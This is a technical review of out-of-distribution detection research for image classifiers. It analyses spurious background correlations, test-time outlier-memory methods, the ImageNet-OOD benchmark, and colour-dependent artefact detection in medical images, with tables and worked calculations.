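A simpler explanation for the measurement than backgrounds is that outliers assigned to one known class often belong to the same unknown class, like the Galápagos fur seals that detectors mistake for sea lions. A low-scoring fur seal will resemble other fur seals more than it resembles a sea lion. Outliers from one test set may also share a photographic style. Comparing outliers assigned to different known classes would show how much of the similarity comes from the test set as a whole. Testing the effect of backgrounds requires changing the background while keeping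 the object, or removing the object.

### Birds, lakes and forests

An older experiment comes closer to such a test. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, used Waterbirds, a data set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of water or land. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate waterbirds from landbirds and varied the share of training birds that appeared on their usual background. The main outliers were pictures of water and land without a known bird. For comparison, they also used three unrelated image sets, two of scenes and one of house numbers. The table gives FPR@95 with the energy score, averaged over four training runs.

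| Training birds on their usual background | Water and land pictures | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The network classified 93.9% of the water pictures as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land pictures as landbirds. In a two-class task, these rates are strong evidence that the background influenced the label.

The evidence that the correlation causes the misses is weaker. At 50%, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, but the detector still accepts 59.9% of the water and land pictures. Raising the share to 90% increases this rate by 14.5 points, but the results varied so much between runs that the standard error is about 9 points. The miss rate on unrelated images shows a larger and clearer rise of 32 points, so a strong correlation seems to harm detection in general. The detector may accept many water and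 land pictures because the training images contained similar scenery, whether or not that scenery helped predict the label.

Ming and colleagues found a similar problem with faces. They trained a network to recognise grey hair on photographs in which 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men, then tested it on bald men. It classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired, and the energy score accepted 71.3%, compared with 13.9% of unrelated images.

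Changing the score helped mainly with the unrelated images. On Waterbirds at the 70% setting, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score lowered the miss rate from 47.5% to 0.8% on the unrelated images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% on the water and land pictures.

SPROD, a newer detector from *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025), addresses the problem by giving each class several means.

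1. Compute one mean embedding per class and assign every training image to the nearest mean.
2. Split each class into the correctly assigned images and those assigned to some other class. A waterbird assigned to "landbird" probably has land behind it.
3. Compute a mean for each group, move every image to the closest group within its own class, and compute the means again.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest of these means.

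With SPROD, an image of a waterbird on land has a mean close to it, so it scores higher. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images can then rise, and the detector rejects more outliers. Across five data sets with misleading backgrounds or similar cues, SPROD lowered FPR@95 by an average of 9.3 points and raised AUROC by an average of 4.7 points compared with the second-best method.

### Using detected outliers to find similar ones

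DCAC and DynProto use the similarity between outliers by collecting suspicious images during testing and lowering the scores of later images that resemble them. Neither method needs labelled outliers or further network training.

DCAC keeps a store of up to 20 images for each known class. It adds a test image to the store of its predicted class if the network's probabilities are spread out more evenly than for 95% of the ID training images. When a store is full, the oldest image leaves. DCAC then changes the logits of each new test image:

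$$\hat f_k(x) = f_k(x) - \alpha \sum_i p_i(k)\,\cos(z, z_i)$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the new image, $z_i$ is the embedding of stored image $i$, and $p_i(k)$ is the probability the network gave to class $k$ for stored image $i$. DCAC keeps only the 20 largest probabilities for each stored image, and $\alpha$ is 0.9 on ImageNet.

Suppose the store for "lakeside" holds 20 images, each with a lakeside probability of 0.4, and the other stores contribute nothing. An outlier with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each image loses 0.9 × 20 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 6.5 from its lakeside logit. A real lakeside photograph with a similarity of 0.6 loses 4.3. If their logits were equal before, the outlier's logit is now 2.2 lower.

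DynProto stores up to 30 images per class, groups similar ones into clusters, and averages each cluster into an outlier prototype. It also computes a mean for each known class from the training images. The score has the same form as NegLabel's, with these averages in place of known and negative names. If $A$ is the total exponentiated similarity to the known classes and $B$ the total for the outlier prototypes, the score is

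$$S(x) = \frac{A}{A + K B}$$

with $K = 5$. An image with $A$ ten times as large as $B$ scores 10/15, or 67%, while one with $A$ equal to $B$ scores 17%. The prototypes come from images the detector has actually received, so DynProto doesn't need to guess the outliers' names.

The table gives FPR@95 with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. ASH-S discards most of the embedding's activations before computing a score. MCM, from *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), is the VLM version of MSP. The far-OOD column averages results on plants, textures and two sets of scenery.

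| Network | Detector | Far-OOD | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ASH-S | 22.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ASH-S with DCAC | 16.3% | 63.4% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 64.8% | 75.9% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MSP with DCAC | 39.8% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MSP with DynProto | 18.7% | 46.7% | 49.5% |
| CLIP-B/16 | MCM | 42.6% | 79.5% | 89.9% |
| CLIP-B/16 | MCM with DCAC | 24.3% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
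| CLIP-B/16 | MCM with DynProto | 9.5% | 51.0% | 37.5% |

DCAC helps much less on NINCO than on the far-OOD sets, while DynProto's gains on NINCO are large. NINCO's images were checked by hand, so known objects in the background can't account for much of this. SSB-hard is less reliable because an estimated 41.6% of its images contain a known class. CLIP with DynProto accepts only 37.5% of all SSB-hard images, so it is almost certainly flagging many that it should accept.

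DynProto averages 21.1% on CLIP over all six outlier sets, compared with 33.7% for the best competing method. Wu and colleagues also tested parts of DynProto separately. Using every stored image as its own prototype lowered the near-OOD miss rate from 84.7% to 48.1%, and adding clustering lowered it to 44.3%. However, the first step also introduced class means from the training images, which MCM lacks. A test with those means and no stored outliers would show how much of the gain comes from outliers resembling one another.

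These methods also complicate failure analysis, because an image's score depends on the images that came before it. The same outlier could be missed early in a test and caught later. Each experiment was run with five random image orders, and a list of misses should likewise show how often each outlier is missed across several orders.

### When the first detections are wrong

Both methods decide what to store without knowing which images are outliers, so they also store some ID images. For its first five batches, DynProto stores images that score below the 5th percentile of ID training images. If the test images score similarly, it will store about 5% of the ID images. MCM detects about 42% of the texture outliers at this threshold. With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, roughly 5 of every 47 stored images, or 11%, would be ID. With 500 ID images for each outlier, 25 ID images would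 be stored for every 0.42 outliers, so about 98% of the stored images would be ID.

After the fifth batch, DynProto selects images with its own score, using the threshold that best divides each batch into two groups, each with similar scores within it. This makes sense when a batch contains many ID images and many outliers. But with 500 ID images per outlier, a batch of 512 contains about one outlier, so both groups will consist almost entirely of ID images. Errors could then reinforce one another, because storing an ID image lowers the scores of similar ID images and makes them more likely to be stored.

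Wu and colleagues varied the ratio of ImageNet images to texture images. DynProto's FPR@95 was 5.8% with equal numbers, 15.9% at 50 ID images per outlier, 29.2% at 100 and 67.0% at 500. NegLabel, which doesn't learn from the test images, stayed between 42% and 45% over this range. The result at 500 to 1 comes from only 100 outliers, but the difference is too large to be chance. An operator who expects outliers to be very rare would therefore do better with NegLabel on these datasets.

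The paper attributes the decline to the smaller variety of outliers in the stores. Adding images of random noise to the test lowered the miss rate at 500 to 1 from 67% to 39%. According to the paper, the noise lowers the selection threshold and keeps ID images out of the stores, which suggests that wrongly stored images also contribute to the problem.

A modest number of wrong images does less harm. Filling the stores with 800 low-scoring crops of ID training images before the test raised DynProto's average miss rate from 21.1% to 22.5%. A similar change raised DCAC's average far-OOD miss rate from 24.3% to 25.8%. Starting with 800 real test outliers lowered these rates to 16.9% and 21.5%, but an operator would rarely have such outliers in advance.

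Stored outliers can also become out of date. When Wu and colleagues changed the outliers from textures to plants and then to two sets of scenery images, separate stores for each class worked better than one large store. They attribute this to the tendency of outliers of one kind to be assigned to a few known classes. Scenery images, for example, would fill only the stores of scenery classes, but they could dominate a shared store and make it less useful for detecting the next kind of outlier.

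### ImageNet-OOD: new classes in a familiar style

DCAC's smaller gains on NINCO raise the question of how much other detectors benefit when outliers differ from the training images in style as well as class. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to measure how well detectors identify new classes when style changes as little as possible. They took the outliers from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's, and removed unsuitable classes in four steps.

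1. They removed the known classes and every broader or narrower category in WordNet.
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. "Herbivore", for example, includes cattle, a known class, but is not above it in the tree.
3. They removed classes that a network might treat as unusual members of a broader known category, like the cat given to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.
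4. They examined the remaining classes by hand and removed those that people can't reliably distinguish from a known class, such as violas and violins.

After a final check for mislabelled images, ImageNet-OOD contained 31,807 images in 637 classes. The fourth step keeps the set clean but excludes some of the hardest outliers, so the dataset can't be used to test how detectors handle nearly identical classes.

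Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for six of these scores. OpenImage-O contains new classes from a different source. The last column uses drawings of known classes as the ID images and ImageNet-OOD photographs as the outliers.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Drawings against ImageNet-OOD |
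|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |

ASH-B, a variant of ASH-S, improves on MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's 4.3-point advantage on OpenImage-O also disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores beats MSP by even one point. In the last column, every score performs below chance, so a drawing of a known object usually gets a higher outlier ranking than a photograph of an unknown one. The newer scores make this error more often than MSP.

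The difference could arise because drawings are further from the training images. To check this, the researchers used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph. They compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as paintings, toys and other renditions. At equal distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct (which clips large activations) flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the difference was not statistically clear.

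At first, all four scores ranked one photograph of an ostrich above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still labelled the ostrich correctly with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the photograph above 95.3% of the outliers. But the energy score ranked it above only 83.7% of them, and ViM and ReAct above only about 61%.

Image style affects out-of-distribution scores even in untrained networks. Yang and colleagues computed the scores on ResNet-50s with random weights, which have not learned any classes. The detectors tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones, while their performance on ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance.

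### What an improved rank can hide

Suppose half the outliers in a test are drawings of new classes and half are ordinary photographs of new classes. A new detector lowers the mean ID percentile rank of the drawings from 20% to 5% but leaves the photographs at 30%. The mean over all outliers falls from 25% to 17.5%, so AUROC rises from 75% to 82.5%. The largest improvements would all be on drawings, and an operator who receives only photographs would gain nothing.

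Yang and colleagues looked at images that MSP ranked high and a newer score ranked low. ViM tended to flag images that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images that contain text. Such images were more prominent in OpenImage-O, which helps explain the larger gains there. Yang and colleagues list only a dozen images per data set and only disagreements in this direction, so their lists don't show which outliers the newer scores miss but MSP catches.

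An analyst can separate the effect of style from that of class by grouping outliers by style before comparing ranks, and by including known classes in the unusual style. If the new detector flags drawings of dogs as readily as drawings of unknown animals, it has become better at recognising drawings. Errors caused by style can discard many correct predictions. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejects 41.9% of the ImageNet-R images that the network labels correctly, and ViM rejects 68.8%.

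A rank can also improve because of a change in the ID images. The overall AUROC is a weighted average over ID images that the classifier labels correctly, a share $a$, and those it mislabels:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

On ImageNet-OOD, switching from MSP to MaxLogit lowers $A_{\text{correct}}$ from 86.9% to 86.3% and raises $A_{\text{wrong}}$ from 54.7% to 61.8%. If the classifier is right 76% of the time, the first change lowers the total by 0.5 points and the second raises it by 1.7. The outliers' positions barely change, and MaxLogit mainly gives higher scores to ID images that the classifier mislabelled. This counts as an improvement when the aim is to detect new classes, but an operator who also wants to catch classification errors would be worse off.

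### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work confirms that style strongly affects detectors. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the AUROC of CLIP-based detectors was more than 20% lower when the images of known classes were corrupted. Training on a few examples per class made the detectors more dependent on style.

The gains over MSP are small on Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose outliers were collected by the same process as the ID images. This also fits the finding of Yang and colleagues, although those outliers are hard to detect for other reasons too.

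Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) report more mixed results in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared outliers only with correctly classified ID images, so a score couldn't gain by ranking misclassified ones higher. On convolutional networks trained on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, MaxLogit and the energy score were still consistently among the best for near-OOD sets. Scores based on decision boundaries or typical class features did better on more distant sets. On a Vision Transformer, two other scores were competitive at every distance, one based on gradients and the other on how well a simplified model could reconstruct the embedding.

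MaxLogit's advantage on near-OOD sets does not necessarily conflict with the ImageNet-OOD result, because the two tests measure different things. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped their outlier sets by distance in CLIP's embedding space, which reflects both an image's content and its appearance, so even their near-OOD sets can differ from the training images in source and style. Repeating their comparison on ImageNet-OOD would show whether the advantage remains when only the class changes.

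## Medical images: when looking like the lesion makes an outlier easier to detect

A drawing or a blurred photograph differs from the training images throughout. In medical images, the change is often a small addition, such as a pen mark beside a mole. Anthony, Liang and colleagues found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) that most detectors flag these additions more reliably when they are similar in colour to the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. Researchers usually assume the opposite, that outliers are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data.

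The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later studies found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it looks like what they are watching.

### Ink on a picture of a known lesion

An artefact is something in an image that is not part of its subject, such as a doctor's ink mark or a colour chart laid on the skin. The region of interest is the part of the image that should contain the features needed for the task. For a classifier that labels skin lesions malignant or benign, this region is the lesion.

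Anthony and colleagues count photographs with artefacts as out-of-distribution. Under the definition used here, these photographs are ID images with covariate shift, because a benign mole with ink beside it is still a benign mole. The argument for flagging them anyway is that artefacts make the diagnosis less reliable. In conference slides with the same title, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an accuracy of 90.8% on ordinary images and 74.3% on images with artefacts. At those rates, a detector that flagged every image with an artefact would discard about three correct diagnoses for each wrong one. Anthony and colleagues reply that a diagnosis can be correct by coincidence, and that an artefact may hide the evidence needed for a reliable diagnosis.

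### How they separated colour from everything else

The main experiments used ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers on 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested detectors on photographs with ink or charts, which they had sorted by colour. They called an artefact similar or dissimilar according to the distance between its average colour and that of the lesions, which is (176, 116, 77) in red, green and blue:

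$$d = \sqrt{(R-176)^2 + (G-116)^2 + (B-77)^2}$$

The cut-off for charts was a distance of 90, which put red, orange and yellow in the similar group and green, blue, black and grey in the other. For example, an orange chart has a distance of 43 and a black one 124.

Red charts might be easier to detect for reasons other than colour, such as the clinic that used them. To test this, the team made colour-swapped copies of the photographs, painting the red, orange and yellow charts black and the other charts the average lesion colour, while keeping the texture. The rest of each photograph is the same, so any change in a detector's score comes from the recolouring.

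The full study covers 40 detectors with 3,795 settings, three types of network and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks also include chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts. The team repeated the training 25 times.

### Red ink and black ink

According to the abstract, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC is 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. This is probably a relative difference, since the paper uses "pp" for percentage points elsewhere. Its tables give an AUROC of 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for all other ink combined. If 31.5% is relative, the AUROC for black ink is about 77.0 / 1.315 = 58.6%, or 18 points lower than for red ink. If it meant percentage points, the AUROC for black ink would be 45.5%, which is worse than chance.

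The table shows AUROC for five scores on a ResNet-18. KNN measures the distance from an embedding to its nearest neighbours among the training images, and Negative-Aware Norm measures the overall size of a layer's activations.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-Aware Norm | 75.6% | 48.5% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| KNN | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
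| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| MSP | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |

Anthony and colleagues call the first three scores feature-based because they use hidden layers. Averaged over ink and charts, the 17 feature-based scores lose 7.1 points of AUROC when the colour is unlike the lesion's. The 13 scores that use the network's output or its final embedding lose 1.5 points. Detectors that require special training of the classifier lose an average of 6.5 points, and those that use a separate model lose 6.8, but the losses vary widely within both groups. One detector, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the image, showed no loss on any of the skin benchmarks.

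A detector with a small loss can still perform poorly. MSP performs about the same on all ink colours and beats the Mahalanobis score on ink that isn't red, but it is barely better than chance on charts, where the Mahalanobis score is almost perfect.

The colour of the ink also changes how many images a detector accepts. At a threshold that accepts 80% of ordinary images, KNN accepts 24% of the photographs with red ink and 57% of those with other ink. The usual threshold is lower, accepting 95% of ordinary images, so it would accept at least as many photographs with ink. These misses matter because accuracy falls by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

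### How much rests on 22 photographs

Only 22 photographs contain red ink alone, compared with 2,342 for the other colours. The published confidence intervals are only about one point either way, but they reflect variation between training runs, all of which were tested on the same 22 photographs. If the ID percentile ranks of these photographs have a standard deviation of 25 points, their mean has a standard error of 25 / √22 = 5.3 points. The true AUROC for red ink could then be about 10 points higher or lower than 77.0%. The large gap also appears on the other two networks, a VGG16 and a Vision Transformer, but they were tested on the same photographs.

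The choice of layer may widen the gap. The team tried the Mahalanobis score at 66 places in the ResNet-18 and reported the best one for each kind of artefact, using the test images to choose it. Luck inflates the best of 66 results more with 22 images than with 2,342. Red ink was easier to detect in most layers, but in some it was no easier than purple or black.

The chart results come from 947 images with charts in similar colours and 1,186 with charts in other colours. The Mahalanobis score's gap between these two groups is only 1.3 points. The study excluded charts that covered 10% or more of the image, because detectors caught nearly all of those whatever their colour.

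Results on the colour-swapped copies support the effect for most feature-based scores. Painting similar charts black lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%, and giving the other charts the lesion colour raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. Of the 17 feature-based scores, 16 got worse after the first change and 12 improved after the second. For Residual, one of the 17, each change lowered AUROC by more than 20 points, so the editing itself can affect a score. The team recoloured only charts, although the effect is much larger for ink. Painting the 22 red ink marks black and a sample of purple ones red would test the effect for ink directly.

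The results on industrial parts add little, because they come from 18 photographs of pills and 16 of metal nuts. For the nuts, the paper's table of colour distances labels blue ink similar and black dissimilar, but the captions of its results tables reverse these labels.

### Changing the heart instead of the artefact

The chest X-ray experiment tests the role of the region of interest more directly. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area on an X-ray. They added small squares of varying brightness at random positions, each covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, and its AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest to the darkest.

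They then reduced the brightness of the heart to a third in every image and trained new networks. The pattern reversed, with AUROC now 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. Because changing the training images changed which squares were easy to detect, the original pattern can't be due to bright squares being more conspicuous in general.

The heart, however, takes up a large part of a chest X-ray, so darkening it also changes how common dark areas are in the training images. Darkening an equally large area irrelevant to the diagnosis would show whether the effect depends on the region of interest or on the overall distribution of brightness.

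### Why colour might be undercounted

Anthony and colleagues suggest that this happens because feature-based scores weigh directions in a layer's features differently. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to deviations in the directions where the training images vary most, which can be found with principal component analysis. Suppose black ink shifts the features by 6 in a direction with variance 16, and red ink shifts them by 2 in a direction with variance 0.25. Black ink causes the larger shift but adds only 36 / 16 = 2.25 to the squared distance, while red ink adds 4 / 0.25 = 16.

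To test whether colour lies in high-variance directions, they measured how well each direction separates similar artefacts from dissimilar ones. If $A_k$ is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by their position along direction $k$, the colour sensitivity is

$$I_k = \max(A_k,\; 1 - A_k)$$

$I_k$ is 0.5 when the direction carries no information about the colour group and 1 when it separates the groups perfectly. In one early layer of the ResNet-18, the rank correlation between $I_k$ and the variance was 0.47, so colour tends to lie in high-variance directions. The correlation is moderate, however, and does not show that the weighting causes the misses. KNN does not divide by the variance, yet its gap for ink is 15.6 points, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation.

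### Removing the colour directions

The proposed remedy is to delete the directions most sensitive to colour before computing the score. The team took the five directions with the highest $I_k$, put them in a matrix $U$, and projected the features $z$ onto what remained:

$$z_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,z$$

They chose the directions using photographs with colour charts and then tested the method on ink. The table gives the AUROC before and after. FeatureNorm, like Negative-Aware Norm, measures the size of the activations, and XOOD-M looks for extreme activation values.

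| Score | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, before | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 75.8% |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 75.3% | 52.9% | 74.5% |
| Negative-Aware Norm | 75.6% | 75.3% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

Deleting the colour directions almost closes the gap for the first three scores, because it improves detection of other ink. This confirms that these directions contribute to the misses, but it does not fully fit the proposed mechanism. If other ink shifted the features strongly in these directions and the Mahalanobis score merely gave those shifts too little weight, deleting the directions would remove part of the signal. The improvement suggests instead that natural variation in these directions masks the ink, which is the problem of irrelevant features that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

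The remedy requires examples of artefacts sorted by colour, and its results depend heavily on how many directions are deleted. With ten deleted instead of five, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to 53.7% for red ink and 59.4% for other ink. An operator would have to choose the number without knowing which artefacts will appear.

The other remedy was to vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images at random. Anthony and colleagues conclude that this does not reliably reduce the gap. But the number of misses matters more to an operator than the gap, and mild variation did well on that measure for feature-based scores. It raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 77.0% to 85.6% for red ink and from 63.6% to 70.9% for other ink. Thirteen of the 17 feature-based scores improved on other ink. MSP also improved on other ink but fell by 6.3 points on red ink. Mild variation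 lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points, while stronger variation lowered it by 5.5 points.

### Why a similar class hides an outlier and a similar colour exposes one

These results are consistent with the misses caused by similar classes on Fi-ImageNet-1k. In that dataset, a diesel locomotive takes the place of the known object, an electric locomotive, and looks enough like it to produce most of the same features in the network. In a photograph with ink, the lesion is still present and produces the features of its known class. The detector can flag the image only if the ink changes those features or adds something unusual.

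A network trained on lesions must respond to reddish-brown areas, so red ink may alter its features strongly. Nothing in its training required it to respond to purple ink. This explanation fits the X-ray experiment, but the study did not measure which features each colour changes. If the explanation is right, a new disease that looks like a known one should still be hard to detect, as with the rare skin conditions in the dermatology study of Roy and colleagues, because the lesion itself is new.

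### Surgical instruments taken for graspers

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical images, includes an example in which a known class makes a new object hard to detect. It tested 24 detectors on three classifiers, one each for brain scans, surgical instruments and cells under a microscope. The instrument classifier learned six instruments and a "No-Instrument" class from videos of gall bladder operations. One set of outliers shows robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs.

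The classifier labelled many of the robotic instruments "Grasper". Its average confidence was 94.0% on these images, compared with 79.1% on the ID images it gave the same label. Scores based on the network's output had an average AUROC of 33.7% on this outlier set, so a typical robotic instrument scored higher than about two thirds of the ID images. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the outliers lie mostly near the graspers. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to use "Grasper" for any instrument that clearly fits no other class. The 79.1% figure is uncertain because all the ID test images come from one video, which has only 40 frames labelled as graspers. Some of the robotic instruments may be built to grasp tissue, which would make the label reasonable.

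Another reported failure may be partly a correct decision. The classifier labelled images of bowel polyps "No-Instrument" and was more confident about them than about ID images. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so the label is literally true of the other 990. The images show a different organ and procedure, but whether they are outliers depends on whether "No-Instrument" means any picture without an instrument or only a view of gall bladder surgery without one.

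In the third reported case, the outliers were brain scans of stroke patients, and the classifier was trained to distinguish healthy people from Alzheimer's patients. Its outputs for the healthy class were nearly the same on stroke scans as on ID scans, so output-based scores could not separate the two sets of scans.

### The gap between features and outputs

Feature-based detectors did much better than output-based ones on near-OOD medical images. The table gives the average AUROC for each type of detector.

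| Information used | Cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 66.1% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Features and outputs | 57.2% | 50.7% | 69.9% |
| Outputs | 55.8% | 49.5% | 52.1% |

One of the six feature-based detectors raises the averages in the first row considerably. It combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and learns how to weight them from examples that include outliers, which gives it an advantage. Without this detector, the averages are 60.9%, 65.4% and 90.6%, so the feature-based detectors' lead over output-based ones shrinks to 5 points on cells but stays large on the other two tasks.

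That detector also seems to respond mainly to differences in equipment and image quality. It separated ID cells almost perfectly from a set with a different cancer, species, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse on another cancer from the same species, scanner and laboratory. The high results on brain scans may have a similar cause, because those outliers come from other collections or another type of scanner.

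On ImageNet, output-based detectors tend to do better than feature-based ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may keep the embeddings of known images closer together. They did not test this explanation.

Smoke from burning tissue in the surgical videos is a case similar to the ink marks. Even the best detectors had trouble separating frames with moderate smoke from clear ones. The energy score had an AUROC of 23.7%, so it usually ranked the smoky frames as more normal than the clear ones. The smoke was often away from the instrument, and a heat map of one such frame shows that the classifier relied on the instrument and largely ignored the smoky area. Gutbrod and colleagues expect that an organ classifier would respond more to smoke, because smoke can hide the features it needs. Training an organ classifier on the same videos would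 test whether the classification task determines which additions to an image a detector misses.
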